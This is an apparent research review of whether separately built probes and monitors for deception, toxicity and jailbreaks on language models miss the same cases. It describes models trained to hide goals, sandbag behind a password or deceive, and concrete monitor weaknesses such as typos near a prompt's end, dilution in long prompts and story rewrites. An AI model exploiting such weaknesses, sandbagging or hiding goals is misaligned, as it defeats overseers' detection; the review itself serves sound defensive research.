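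Cooney and colleagues suspected that some models in such tests were not really lying, because fine-tuning might have changed their beliefs or taught them a reflexive response. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned it. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so chance is 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained-in lies. A monitor that received the written reasoning scored 0.82, though it had an advantage because the models were selected for having revealing reasoning.

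Balanced accuracy can be low because a threshold doesn't suit the new data, so this may not be another shared blind spot. In EleutherAI's results, one baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. It ranked most pairs correctly, and a different threshold would have made it useful.

The detection threshold determines which errors poor transfer causes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) applied detectors trained on one dataset to another, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies. For Qwen models, the detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. With a threshold set to limit false alarms, the same poor transfer would have caused the detectors to miss lies instead.

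### Broader data and more general features

Later probes have detected most of the lies in Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of these models and one of their own, using false denials of a hidden goal. Five of the eight models had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997, and the two that hid a belief about the user's gender had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83. The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. This model may not have been aware of its goal when asked, because AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Some apparent probe failures may therefore come from labels that count sincere denials as lies.

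These probes learned from 28 families of data, mostly conversations in which the text itself reveals that a statement is false. Detecting a hidden goal requires more than the text, so the transfer to that task is substantial. Detection of sabotage by AI agents also kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so this trend shows the value of more data rather than more kinds of data.

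Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, found that combining datasets did not improve transfer. They used roughly 5,000 examples per training run and asked the model to judge itself, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used many more examples and trained separate classifiers on the activations. Nobody has isolated which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

A builder may also be able to get better transfer from the same data. Yoo and Skapars found the 100 principal components of the activations on roleplaying examples, which are the directions along which those activations varied most. They searched for the components that helped most on a target dataset, but still fitted the probe's weights only to roleplaying. AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14 components, and from 0.706 to 0.929 on one of the insider-trading datasets with about 15. The search used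 labelled examples from the target dataset, so these figures are upper bounds for a builder who has none.

Without target labels, the gains were smaller. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how well the component would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily generally did not transfer. That probe had relied on features specific to roleplaying, although more general ones were available. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

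*Rift* (2026) also found that deception probes can transfer between prompt formats and between model families. Within a family, the mean AUROC across formats was 0.873. Some of this transfer depended on prompt structure, especially between families.

### From transfer scores to joint misses

A transfer matrix of miss rates can show that two probes share a blind spot, even without case-by-case records. If each probe misses 95% of some kind of lie at the thresholds an operator would use, at least 90% of those lies get past both. AUROC is weaker evidence, because a value of 0.55 could come from a probe that catches a tenth of the lies without false positives and ranks the rest at random. Two such probes might catch different tenths, and so catch a fifth of the lies together.

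Miss rates can also show that a second probe is nearly useless as a backup on a particular kind of lie. In the earlier example, B could catch at most two percentage points of A's misses.

A transfer matrix can't show that two good probes fail independently. If each misses 10% of a dataset, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Two probes can back each other up only on lies that both usually detect, which requires good transfer if they were trained on different kinds of lie. Poor transfer is therefore evidence against redundancy on the kinds of lie where it occurs. Where transfer is good, redundancy is possible, but the matrix doesn't show whether the remaining misses overlap. The scores used to compute the matrix are enough to count the overlapping misses.

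## What direct comparisons of probes have found

Researchers have often compared probes for the same concept directly, but they have rarely counted the cases that both probes miss. They nearly always report the angle between the probes' directions, the correlation between their scores, or each probe's error rate. A few have measured how well two detectors work together, which is closer to counting shared misses. Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, such as the training instructions or the layer, so they suggest which choices are likely to change what a probe misses.

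### Different training instructions

The pair of instructions used to train a probe affects its performance far more than the other choices that Natarajan and colleagues varied. To see whether probes trained on different instructions also detect different things, they took 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, forgery and white lies, from a published taxonomy. They had a language model write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each kind, then trained one probe per pair, keeping the layer, statements and tokens the same. They then calculated the correlation between every two probes' scores across ten test datasets.

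The probes fell into a few clusters. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. A looser cluster, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.90, included bluffing, concealment and overt lies. The probes' names don't reliably show which ones are alike. The probes for forgery and white lies are nearly duplicates despite their quite different names, and the probe for counterfeiting was in no cluster, even though counterfeiting sounds much like forgery.

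With correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, a second probe would add little. If those correlations hold among deceptive responses and the scores are normally distributed, two probes that each miss 10% of deceptive responses will both miss 6.1 to 8.3% of them. The published figures cover honest and deceptive responses together, which could inflate them because both probes tend to score deceptive responses higher. That effect is small here because the probes are fairly weak. With an AUROC of 0.7, a correlation of 0.82 within each class produces 0.84 overall. Pooling ten datasets could inflate the figures more. If both probes score one dataset's responses higher than another's, perhaps because of its format, their scores will be correlated even if they miss different lies within each dataset.

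The study also found that specialised probes can help. A probe with Apollo's default instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset with hindsight raised the mean to 0.797. Taking the highest of 16 noisy scores inflates the result, so the researchers also chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, which suggests that the probes have different strengths.

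These averages come from using one probe per dataset, but an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of lie to expect. Nobody ran the 16 probes together and counted the lies that all of them missed, which would have been many on some datasets. The biggest improvement was on a set of lies about known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.697 catches between 5 and 6% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The other specialised probes did no better on that dataset, so any two of them would together miss nearly 90% of the lies.

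The paper describes only a few individual errors. In one, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. One example can't show how common it is for only one of the two probes to raise a false alarm.

### Different training samples

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on a small Gemma model. Each was a logistic regression fitted to its own 500 examples from the same source. The researchers describe the probes as diverse because the mean cosine between their directions was 0.25. But a cosine of 0.25 is compatible with almost any amount of overlap in what the probes miss.

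A probe trained on a few hundred examples learns a direction with two parts. One part tracks toxicity and should be roughly the same for every sample. The other fits accidents of the particular examples. Activations have more than a thousand numbers even in a small model, so the accidental parts from two samples can be almost at right angles. Write *u* for the shared part and *n* for the accidental part:

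w_A = u + n_A

w_B = u + n_B

If *u* has a squared length of 1 and each *n* has a squared length of 3, the cosine is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, the same as the average for the toxicity probes. The correlation between the two probes' scores also depends on how much the activations vary along each part:

| Variance along *u* | Variance along *n* | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 100/(100 + 3) = 0.97 |
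| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1/(1 + 12) = 0.08 |

This assumes that the activations vary independently along the three parts. In the first row the probes are near duplicates, and in the last they have little in common. Wehner and Fritz rescaled each number in the activations to have the same variance, but the numbers are correlated, so some directions still vary much more than others. In simulations by Ying and colleagues, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1% of the variance in how well probes transferred, while the covariance-weighted version always explained at least 95%.

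In the toxicity experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic text with a penalty whenever a probe scored its activations as toxic, so training favored activations that hid toxicity from that probe. The probes used for the penalty had AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 in a run without the penalty. Probes not used in training also declined, from 0.957 to between 0.943 and 0.947. If the probes had relied on unrelated features, this second group should have been unaffected. The declines are small and come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence that the probes rely on overlapping features. Wehner and Fritz concluded that diverse probes brought little practical benefit, because retraining a probe afterwards worked about as well as using diverse ones.

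Using data collected by someone else could change a probe more than drawing a fresh sample from the same source. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) learned a direction for each of 32 visual concepts from each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the two versions by cosine similarity. It also used each collection to label individual neurons with the concepts they respond to. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly, 69 received very different labels from the two collections, so the choice of data can change what a researcher thinks a network represents. But the paper did not count the images that both versions of a concept's direction would misclassify.

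### Different layers

Probes at different depths of a model also tend to have different directions. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained toxicity probes at many layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes at adjacent layers had moderately similar directions, but the cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of layers. According to the paper, this suggests that the representation of toxicity rotates substantially as text passes through the model.

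That may be right, but a low cosine between layers is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wehner and Fritz's probes had an average cosine of 0.25 at the same layer, where rotation between layers can't be the cause. The two studies used different models and data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. To separate rotation from sampling noise, a researcher would also have to train several probes per layer on different samples. Even if the direction does rotate between layers, that wouldn't show that the probes miss different cases, since two layers can represent the same information along different directions.

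A better test is whether combining layers reduces errors, and it did in a study at Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

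The all-layer probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list, so its score is a sum:

s = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_L · h_L + b

This amounts to one linear probe per layer, with all the weights fitted together. The improvement suggests that the layers provide partly different evidence, or at least that their noise partly cancels. It doesn't show how often two separately trained single-layer probes would miss the same attack, because fitting the weights together lets each layer compensate for the others.

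Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a design that is closer to running separate probes. It trains a linear probe at each of six layers and averages the scores, leaving out any layer where the probe fitted the training data poorly. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, this ensemble detected hidden side tasks with an AUROC of 0.89. Their transformer probe, which uses the same six layers, reached 0.98. But it also uses many tokens, while the linear probes use one, and that difference may explain the gap.

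### Different methods

Two teams might also use different kinds of classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoders, which seemed likely to add something new. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. Researchers can often describe these features in words. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples and fitted a logistic regression to those.

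They then tested whether adding this probe to a pool of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, improved results. For each of 113 classification datasets, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the sparse-autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 datasets, but adding it to the pool slightly reduced the average test AUROC. Adding it did not raise the average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

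This is good evidence that the new method seldom produces a better single probe, but weak evidence about redundancy, because only one probe from the pool was used at a time. Suppose an ordinary probe and a sparse-autoencoder probe each miss 10% of cases and never miss the same one. Choosing one of them leaves 10% of cases undetected, while raising an alarm when either probe flags a case catches them all.

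In one experiment in the same paper, two methods did make different errors. The experiment used a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in which about a quarter of the labels seemed to be wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a classifier with a single sparse-autoencoder feature on the original labels, then tested both against the corrected ones. The two were about equally accurate overall, but the single-feature classifier was considerably better on the mislabelled sentences, so the logistic regression must have been better on the rest. The logistic regression had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes, which is harder for a classifier with only one feature. Neither classifier was very accurate, and the paper doesn't report how many sentences both got wrong.

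Published comparisons of other method choices mostly examine which one performs best. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes for each of three behaviours, using two fitting methods and several ways of combining tokens. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations, but the other fitting method was better at detecting sycophancy. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models, but similar AUROCs don't show whether the designs miss the same cases.

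Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report separate miss rates for different kinds of attack, which are more informative. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The three below learned from the same short prompts:

| Kind of attack | Linear probe, averaging all tokens | Attention probe | Attention probe, highest-scoring window |
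|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a very long prompt | 99.1% missed | 87.9% missed | 3.0% missed |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% missed | 2.4% missed | 2.4% missed |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% missed | 43.4% missed | 42.5% missed |

The attention probe averages over tokens using learned weights. Both kinds of average can dilute a short request placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. At least 87% of these attacks must get past both of the first two probes, however their errors are correlated. The third probe avoids this shared weakness because it averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the result.

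On attacks rewritten as stories, the two attention probes have almost the same miss rate, but the table doesn't show whether they miss the same attacks. The share that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 42.5%, and would be 18.4% if their errors were independent. Google's researchers had the scores to calculate the actual share, but the paper reports each probe's errors separately.

### Different random seeds

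Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe design with 100 random seeds. They measured error as a weighted average of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data, instead of a middling one, typically lowered this error by only 0.003. Switching from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. Seeds therefore do affect how a probe handles unfamiliar inputs, but validation data didn't reliably identify the good ones.

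A small effect on average error doesn't mean that the seeds produce the same errors. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) discusses a regularity in trained classifiers: two that differ only in their random seed disagree about as often as each is wrong. With two classes, this determines how many errors they share. If each classifier is wrong on a share *m* of cases and both are wrong on a share *d*, they disagree on 2(m − d). Setting this equal to *m* gives

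d = m/2

About half of each classifier's errors are shared with the other. At a 10% error rate, both would be wrong on 5% of cases, five times the rate under independence. This rule is approximate, counts misses and false alarms together, and comes from classifiers other than probes. It might hold for larger probes whose solutions depend on their starting weights. The errors of simple linear probes should overlap much more, since different seeds lead to nearly the same solution.

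### Probes alongside text monitors

The comparisons so far involve detectors that all use the monitored model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe was a good complement to an external classifier, which uses only the text. They compared their probe with two external classifiers, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size. All three were trained on the same distribution of exchanges. On the attack data, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the small classifier's was lower than the one between the two external classifiers' scores.

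Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's let through fewer attacks than any other combination the researchers tried, and substantially fewer than either detector alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores gave only a modest improvement. The researchers tuned the weights on the test data, which favours every combination, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

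Cunningham and colleagues attribute the result to more independent errors. Their correlation is between scores, however, and two other factors could have contributed to the gain:

- The probe was more accurate than the smaller external classifier, so it might have been a better partner even if its errors overlapped just as much.
- An average can benefit from different false alarms as well as different misses. If two detectors give high scores to different innocent conversations, the average is less extreme on both. The operator can then lower the threshold without refusing more conversations, and so catch more attacks.

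Greater accuracy doesn't easily explain the lower correlation, though. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, compared text monitors that look for sabotaged code and found that the more skilled ones generally agreed more, because they recognised the same real attacks. The probe was more skilled than the smaller external classifier but agreed less with the other one. The probe had also learned from labels produced by yet another external classifier, which would tend to make it more like them. Using activations instead of text therefore seems a likely cause of the difference. (Jha also found that correlation between scores barely predicted how much a pair of monitors gained from being combined, so the lower correlation can't by itself account for the better combination.)

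Hollinsworth and colleagues' results also put a minimum on how much a probe can add to a text monitor. For any two detectors,

P(A catches and B misses) ≥ P(A catches) − P(B catches)

At a 1% false-alarm rate, one study's best probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of an agent's steps toward a hidden task than a text monitor did. So of all the steps that counted as positive, the probe caught at least a quarter that the monitor missed. It is unclear whether the monitor caught any that the probe missed. The study fitted both thresholds to the test data, and the monitor did not have the agent's written reasoning.

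The same study includes a case where text monitors might all miss the same false answers. Some models developed in China repeat official positions on politically sensitive topics even when these are false, and if an operator's only monitors are models that do the same, they might not flag such answers. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that text monitors from such models would fail. Probes on these models separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

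When Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned eight models trained to hide a goal, a simple measure that doesn't use activations did about as well as a probe. The measure is based on the probabilities the model assigned to admitting or denying that it had lied. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The two might be detecting the same thing, in which case running both would add little.

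*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared how well a linear probe and signals from the model's output, such as how consistent its answers are, detect wrong answers to financial questions. On questions where the model gave the same answer eight times out of eight, the probe's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.77, while the best output signal's was between 0.55 and 0.63. Where the model was less sure, the output signals were more informative and the probe's advantage shrank. With one model, the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious contained 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for a combination of output signals. At least 7% of all errors were therefore ones that reviewing the probe's top 20% would have found and reviewing the combination's top 20% would have missed.

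For deception, the most direct test is to compare a text monitor alone with the same monitor given a probe's output. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim did this in 2025 with probes of Apollo's type, according to Natarajan and colleagues. The 2025 study also confirmed that these probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. Such a probe can add false alarms on text that the monitor alone would have recognised as fiction, so its benefit depends on how many false alarms it adds as well as how much missed deception it catches.

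### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have counted the cases that all the probes miss when separate teams build them for the same concept. In each study of language-model probes above, one team built all the probes it compared. The table shows how close each comparison comes to measuring how often probes miss the same cases.

| What differed | Study | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
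| Instructions | Natarajan and colleagues | Correlation of scores, and each probe's AUROC |
| Training sample | Wehner and Fritz | Angle between directions |
| Layer | *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* | Angle between directions |
| Method | Kantamneni and colleagues | AUROC of the one method chosen |
| Design and seed | Kramár and colleagues | Each probe's error rates |
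| Activations or text | Cunningham and colleagues | Correlation of scores, and errors of the combination |

The best evidence for separate failures comes from combining a probe with a text monitor, because Cunningham and colleagues measured errors after combining the two. There is also good evidence that changing how a probe handles long prompts leads to different misses, at least for attacks hidden in those prompts. Changing the instructions gives probes different strengths, but some quite different wordings produce nearly identical probes. The evidence that new samples or layers lead to different misses is much weaker, because it consists mostly of angles between probe directions.

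Experiments by a single team could overestimate or underestimate how often probes from separate teams fail together. One team's probes may all inherit the same labelling mistakes or the same bug, which would make their failures overlap more than those of probes from separate teams. But a team that sets out to study diversity may also try a wider range of options than separate teams would choose. For example, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, while two teams short of time might both have copied Apollo's instructions.

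The missing count of shared errors would take little work. Natarajan and colleagues already have their probes' scores on common test cases, so they would only need to set thresholds and count the lies that both probes in each pair missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their training data and probes, so another team could build a probe without using them, then run it and a released probe on the same new transcripts.

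## What separately built probes still share

Apollo Research, LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme in London) and the UK AI Security Institute have each published work with deception probes, on different models and for different purposes, but their training data have a common origin. Even probes with unrelated data can share an ambiguous label, examples written by the same language model, or the activations of the model they monitor. Any of these could lead them to make the same mistakes.

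### The same statements and instructions

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published a collection of simple true and false statements on six topics, including cities and animals. *Representation Engineering* combined statements from it with instructions to be honest or dishonest. Apollo trained its probe on these combinations, and the other two teams did the same. Natarajan and colleagues at LASR Labs used a probe trained this way as their baseline. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the Institute used one to look for models that deliberately underperform.

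| | Apollo Research | LASR Labs | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Azaria and Mitchell's | Azaria and Mitchell's, plus 11 new sets in one experiment | Azaria and Mitchell's |
| Standard instruction | Pretend to be an honest or dishonest person | The same, with "deceptive" for "dishonest" | The same as Apollo's |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
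| Monitored model | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 2 9B, and Llama-3.3-70B in one experiment | Six models, two of them made from Llama-3.3-70B |

The teams also overlap, since Satvik Golechha and Joseph Bloom co-wrote both the LASR Labs paper and the Institute's. The shared instructions probably matter more than the shared statements, because LASR Labs found that changing the instructions affected performance far more than changing the statements. LASR Labs also tried 57 new pairs of instructions, so not all of its probes are closely related to Apollo's.

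Detectors trained on Azaria and Mitchell's statements have repeatedly had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's own classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements. In 2024, another researcher trained a lie detector on the same statements, using a different fitting method and a different model, and it tended to flag the answer "no" even when that was correct. The Institute's probes reacted to double negatives. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues describe the statements as regular in syntax, with little variation in phrasing. A probe trained on them may have had too few chances to learn that a negative sentence can be honest.

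The 2024 researcher also retrained the detector on different random samples of the statements. The new detectors mostly kept the old one's quirks, such as flagging a program that prints "do as i say" much more strongly than one that prints "hello world". Resampling from the same collection therefore did little to make their false alarms differ, although the researcher compared the detectors by eye and did not count their shared errors.

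### The probes in the sandbagging audit

Taylor and colleagues tested their probes in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming without knowing how the red team had made them.

The probes did well on one of the two models, Cedar, which the red team had made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. But its probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests. The scores fell when the researchers supplied the password after the game. The difference remained when they controlled for whether Cedar had answered correctly, so the probes were not just detecting wrong answers.

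The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. It estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was underperforming, and a more than 90% chance that each of the three innocent models was.

In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception in games that Cedar played correctly than in games where it blundered because of its training. Taylor and colleagues call this result confusing. The red team had expected deception probes to struggle with this task, because a model can lose at tic-tac-toe without saying anything false. That might explain scores unrelated to blunders, but it doesn't explain a reversal. A second team using the same recipe might well have found the same reversal. If so, the two teams' probes would have agreed, wrongly, about which games were suspicious.

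The audit also shows that knowing one probe's errors can help predict another's. The red team had seen deception probes react to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options in other models. It trained one innocent model and one underperforming model to produce both, expecting false alarms, and got many. The blue team could see what was triggering the probes but had no clean way to correct for it.

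Another false alarm arose because the blue team used a handful of simple exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, as a baseline. Compared with these, the scores of an innocent model called Maple looked suspiciously high. The effect disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set of conversations. Two different probes could raise the same false alarms if their builders set thresholds using the same unrepresentative conversations.

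### What the label means

In Apollo's recipe, the researchers insert the model's reply themselves, so the model never decides to lie. The label records only that the model was told to be dishonest. Builders hope the probe will detect lying, but a probe that detects the instruction to lie would fit the training data just as well.

If every team uses this label, all their probes could miss a model that lies without being told to, and flag one that ignores the instruction to lie and tells the truth. Testing the probes on new examples of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because those examples are labeled the same way.

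In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a similar ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit always equals the expected answer. A builder who trains a probe on these conversations may intend to detect the truth, but a probe for the expected answer would be trained on exactly the same labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

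With rivals, the true bit and the expected answer are opposite, so any pair of cases that the probe ranks correctly for one is ranked incorrectly for the other. The probe's AUROC for one is therefore exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other. If the probe has learned the expected answer, its AUROC for the true bit will be below chance.

This happened with a Gemma model that Jayabahu had trained with rewards to deceive rivals every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when rivals asked. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so separating the two meanings may not account for the whole improvement.

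The same reversal appeared in reward-trained models from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen). In every model that almost always deceived rivals, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of at most 0.056. These probes were fitted separately to different models, yet they all tracked the wrong thing. The exceptions were two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and their probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

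But an ambiguous label doesn't always lead to the same mistake. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two probes on one Llama model with slightly different prompt instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. If two teams had built these probes, neither could have told from its own validation results whose probe worked.

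The game is much simpler than real deception. The answer is a single character, and the prompt states the secret, so the probes may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu did not test whether perfect aliasing caused the failures that other teams have reported.

The 2024 lie detector gives some evidence of what a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions detects. When the researcher asked a Mistral model to lie and it answered truthfully, the detector scored the reply as honest, so it was not just responding to the request for a lie. But it also flagged correct code and correct reasoning, and it flagged fiction much more than factual writing. Replacing "dollars" with an invented currency in a simple subtraction problem raised the score. The researcher suggested that the detector might be responding to anything other than the recall of familiar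 facts.

That would make sense, because the honest examples in the training data all state facts. Later teams using Apollo's instructions also found that their probes flagged fiction. When the 2024 researcher added fiction labelled as honest to the training data, the false alarms on fiction stopped, but those on code and reasoning continued. A detector trained the same way on a different model, Phi-3, mostly did not flag fiction, but it also failed to flag invented answers to unanswerable questions, which the Mistral detector had flagged.

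Probes can also learn to rely on text that gives the behaviour away, such as a system prompt asking for it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing such text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. If two teams create their positive examples by asking for the behaviour, both probes could learn to depend on the request. They would then be weakest when a model misbehaves without being asked. *False Sense of Security* (2026) also links poor generalisation in probes for malicious prompts to reliance on patterns in the text.

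### Language models as writers and labellers

Writing thousands of examples by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. Natarajan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write their new pairs of instructions. Taylor and colleagues used that model and GPT-5 to write the 53 conversations they checked their probes on. If Claude tends to write unusually obvious lies, for example, both projects' examples may include too few subtle ones, and neither team would notice from its own results alone.

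Labelling mistakes could be a worse problem. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large training set, but consistent ones don't. Suppose a language model labels 5% of lies as honest, and these are always answers that are technically true but misleading. Two teams that use this labeller will both train their probes to classify such answers as honest. If they also use it to label their test data, the test labels will contain the same mistakes, so both probes will appear to be correct.

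Using a different language model for each team helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same ones. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten possible answers per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random.

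Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture, but models from different companies could still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. On those questions they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

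These figures measure which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they were wrong together, so we can't tell from them how many labelling mistakes two teams would share.

Another experiment in the same study is closer to labelling. Twenty language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared their ratings with human ones. For pairs of models with average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every sensible model will seem to have rated it too high.

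Kim and colleagues also had some models judge other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, a language model that checks labels written by a similar model could approve some of the errors they share. Having people check a sample of the labels would help if the sample includes difficult cases and the people don't see the model's verdict first.

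### The same activations

Two linear probes at the same layer of one model score the same numbers with different weights. If something in the text changes the activation from *h* to *h* + *d*, the scores of probes A and B change by

Δs_A = w_A · d

Δs_B = w_B · d

These changes can differ in size, and one score could rise while the other falls. But two good probes must both respond to whatever distinguishes deceptive responses from honest ones, so a disturbance that weakens this difference will tend to lower both scores, even if the probes were built from different data.

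In the ICML workshop paper *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the effect had faded to less than 15% of its original size. They also trained probes to detect malicious prompts and introduced about three typos near the end of each test prompt. With false alarms held to 1%, the typos raised the share of malicious prompts that a linear probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

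The study tested five probe designs, all at one layer of one Llama model, on the same altered prompts. The last two columns show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of malicious prompts each design caught after the typing mistakes, at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | Tokens used | Mistakes near the end | Mistakes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token of the prompt | 12.0 | 6.9 |
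| Linear, on an average | Last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, averaged | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Mistakes near the end of the prompt seriously harmed only the probe that used the last token. A more complex classifier didn't help, as a small neural network given the same token lost 12.5 points. Two teams' probes that both use the last token are therefore vulnerable to the same mistakes, even if their classifiers are very different. Mistakes spread throughout the prompt affected every design, though some much more than others.

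David and colleagues report the average loss for each design, but not which prompts each one missed. Another result suggests that some data are difficult for all five designs. When the researchers tested the probes on a dataset left out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 even without typing mistakes, and it varied mainly with the dataset left out.

The researchers easily avoided the damage near the end of a prompt by adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the prompt and training the linear probe on the last of those tokens instead. The same typing mistakes then lowered the probe's performance by only 0.6 points. For this kind of disturbance, a probe on the last added token would probably be a better backup for one at the end of the prompt than a second probe at the end of the prompt.

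Some disturbances may affect the underlying information and not just one position. Haller and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, translated them or changed their word order, then trained new probes on the altered statements. Retraining should fix a probe that was merely fitted to the wrong phrasing, but on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, both a linear probe and a small neural network still got worse as the wording became less like ordinary text. So did a third method, which asks the model whether the statement is true and doesn't use activations.

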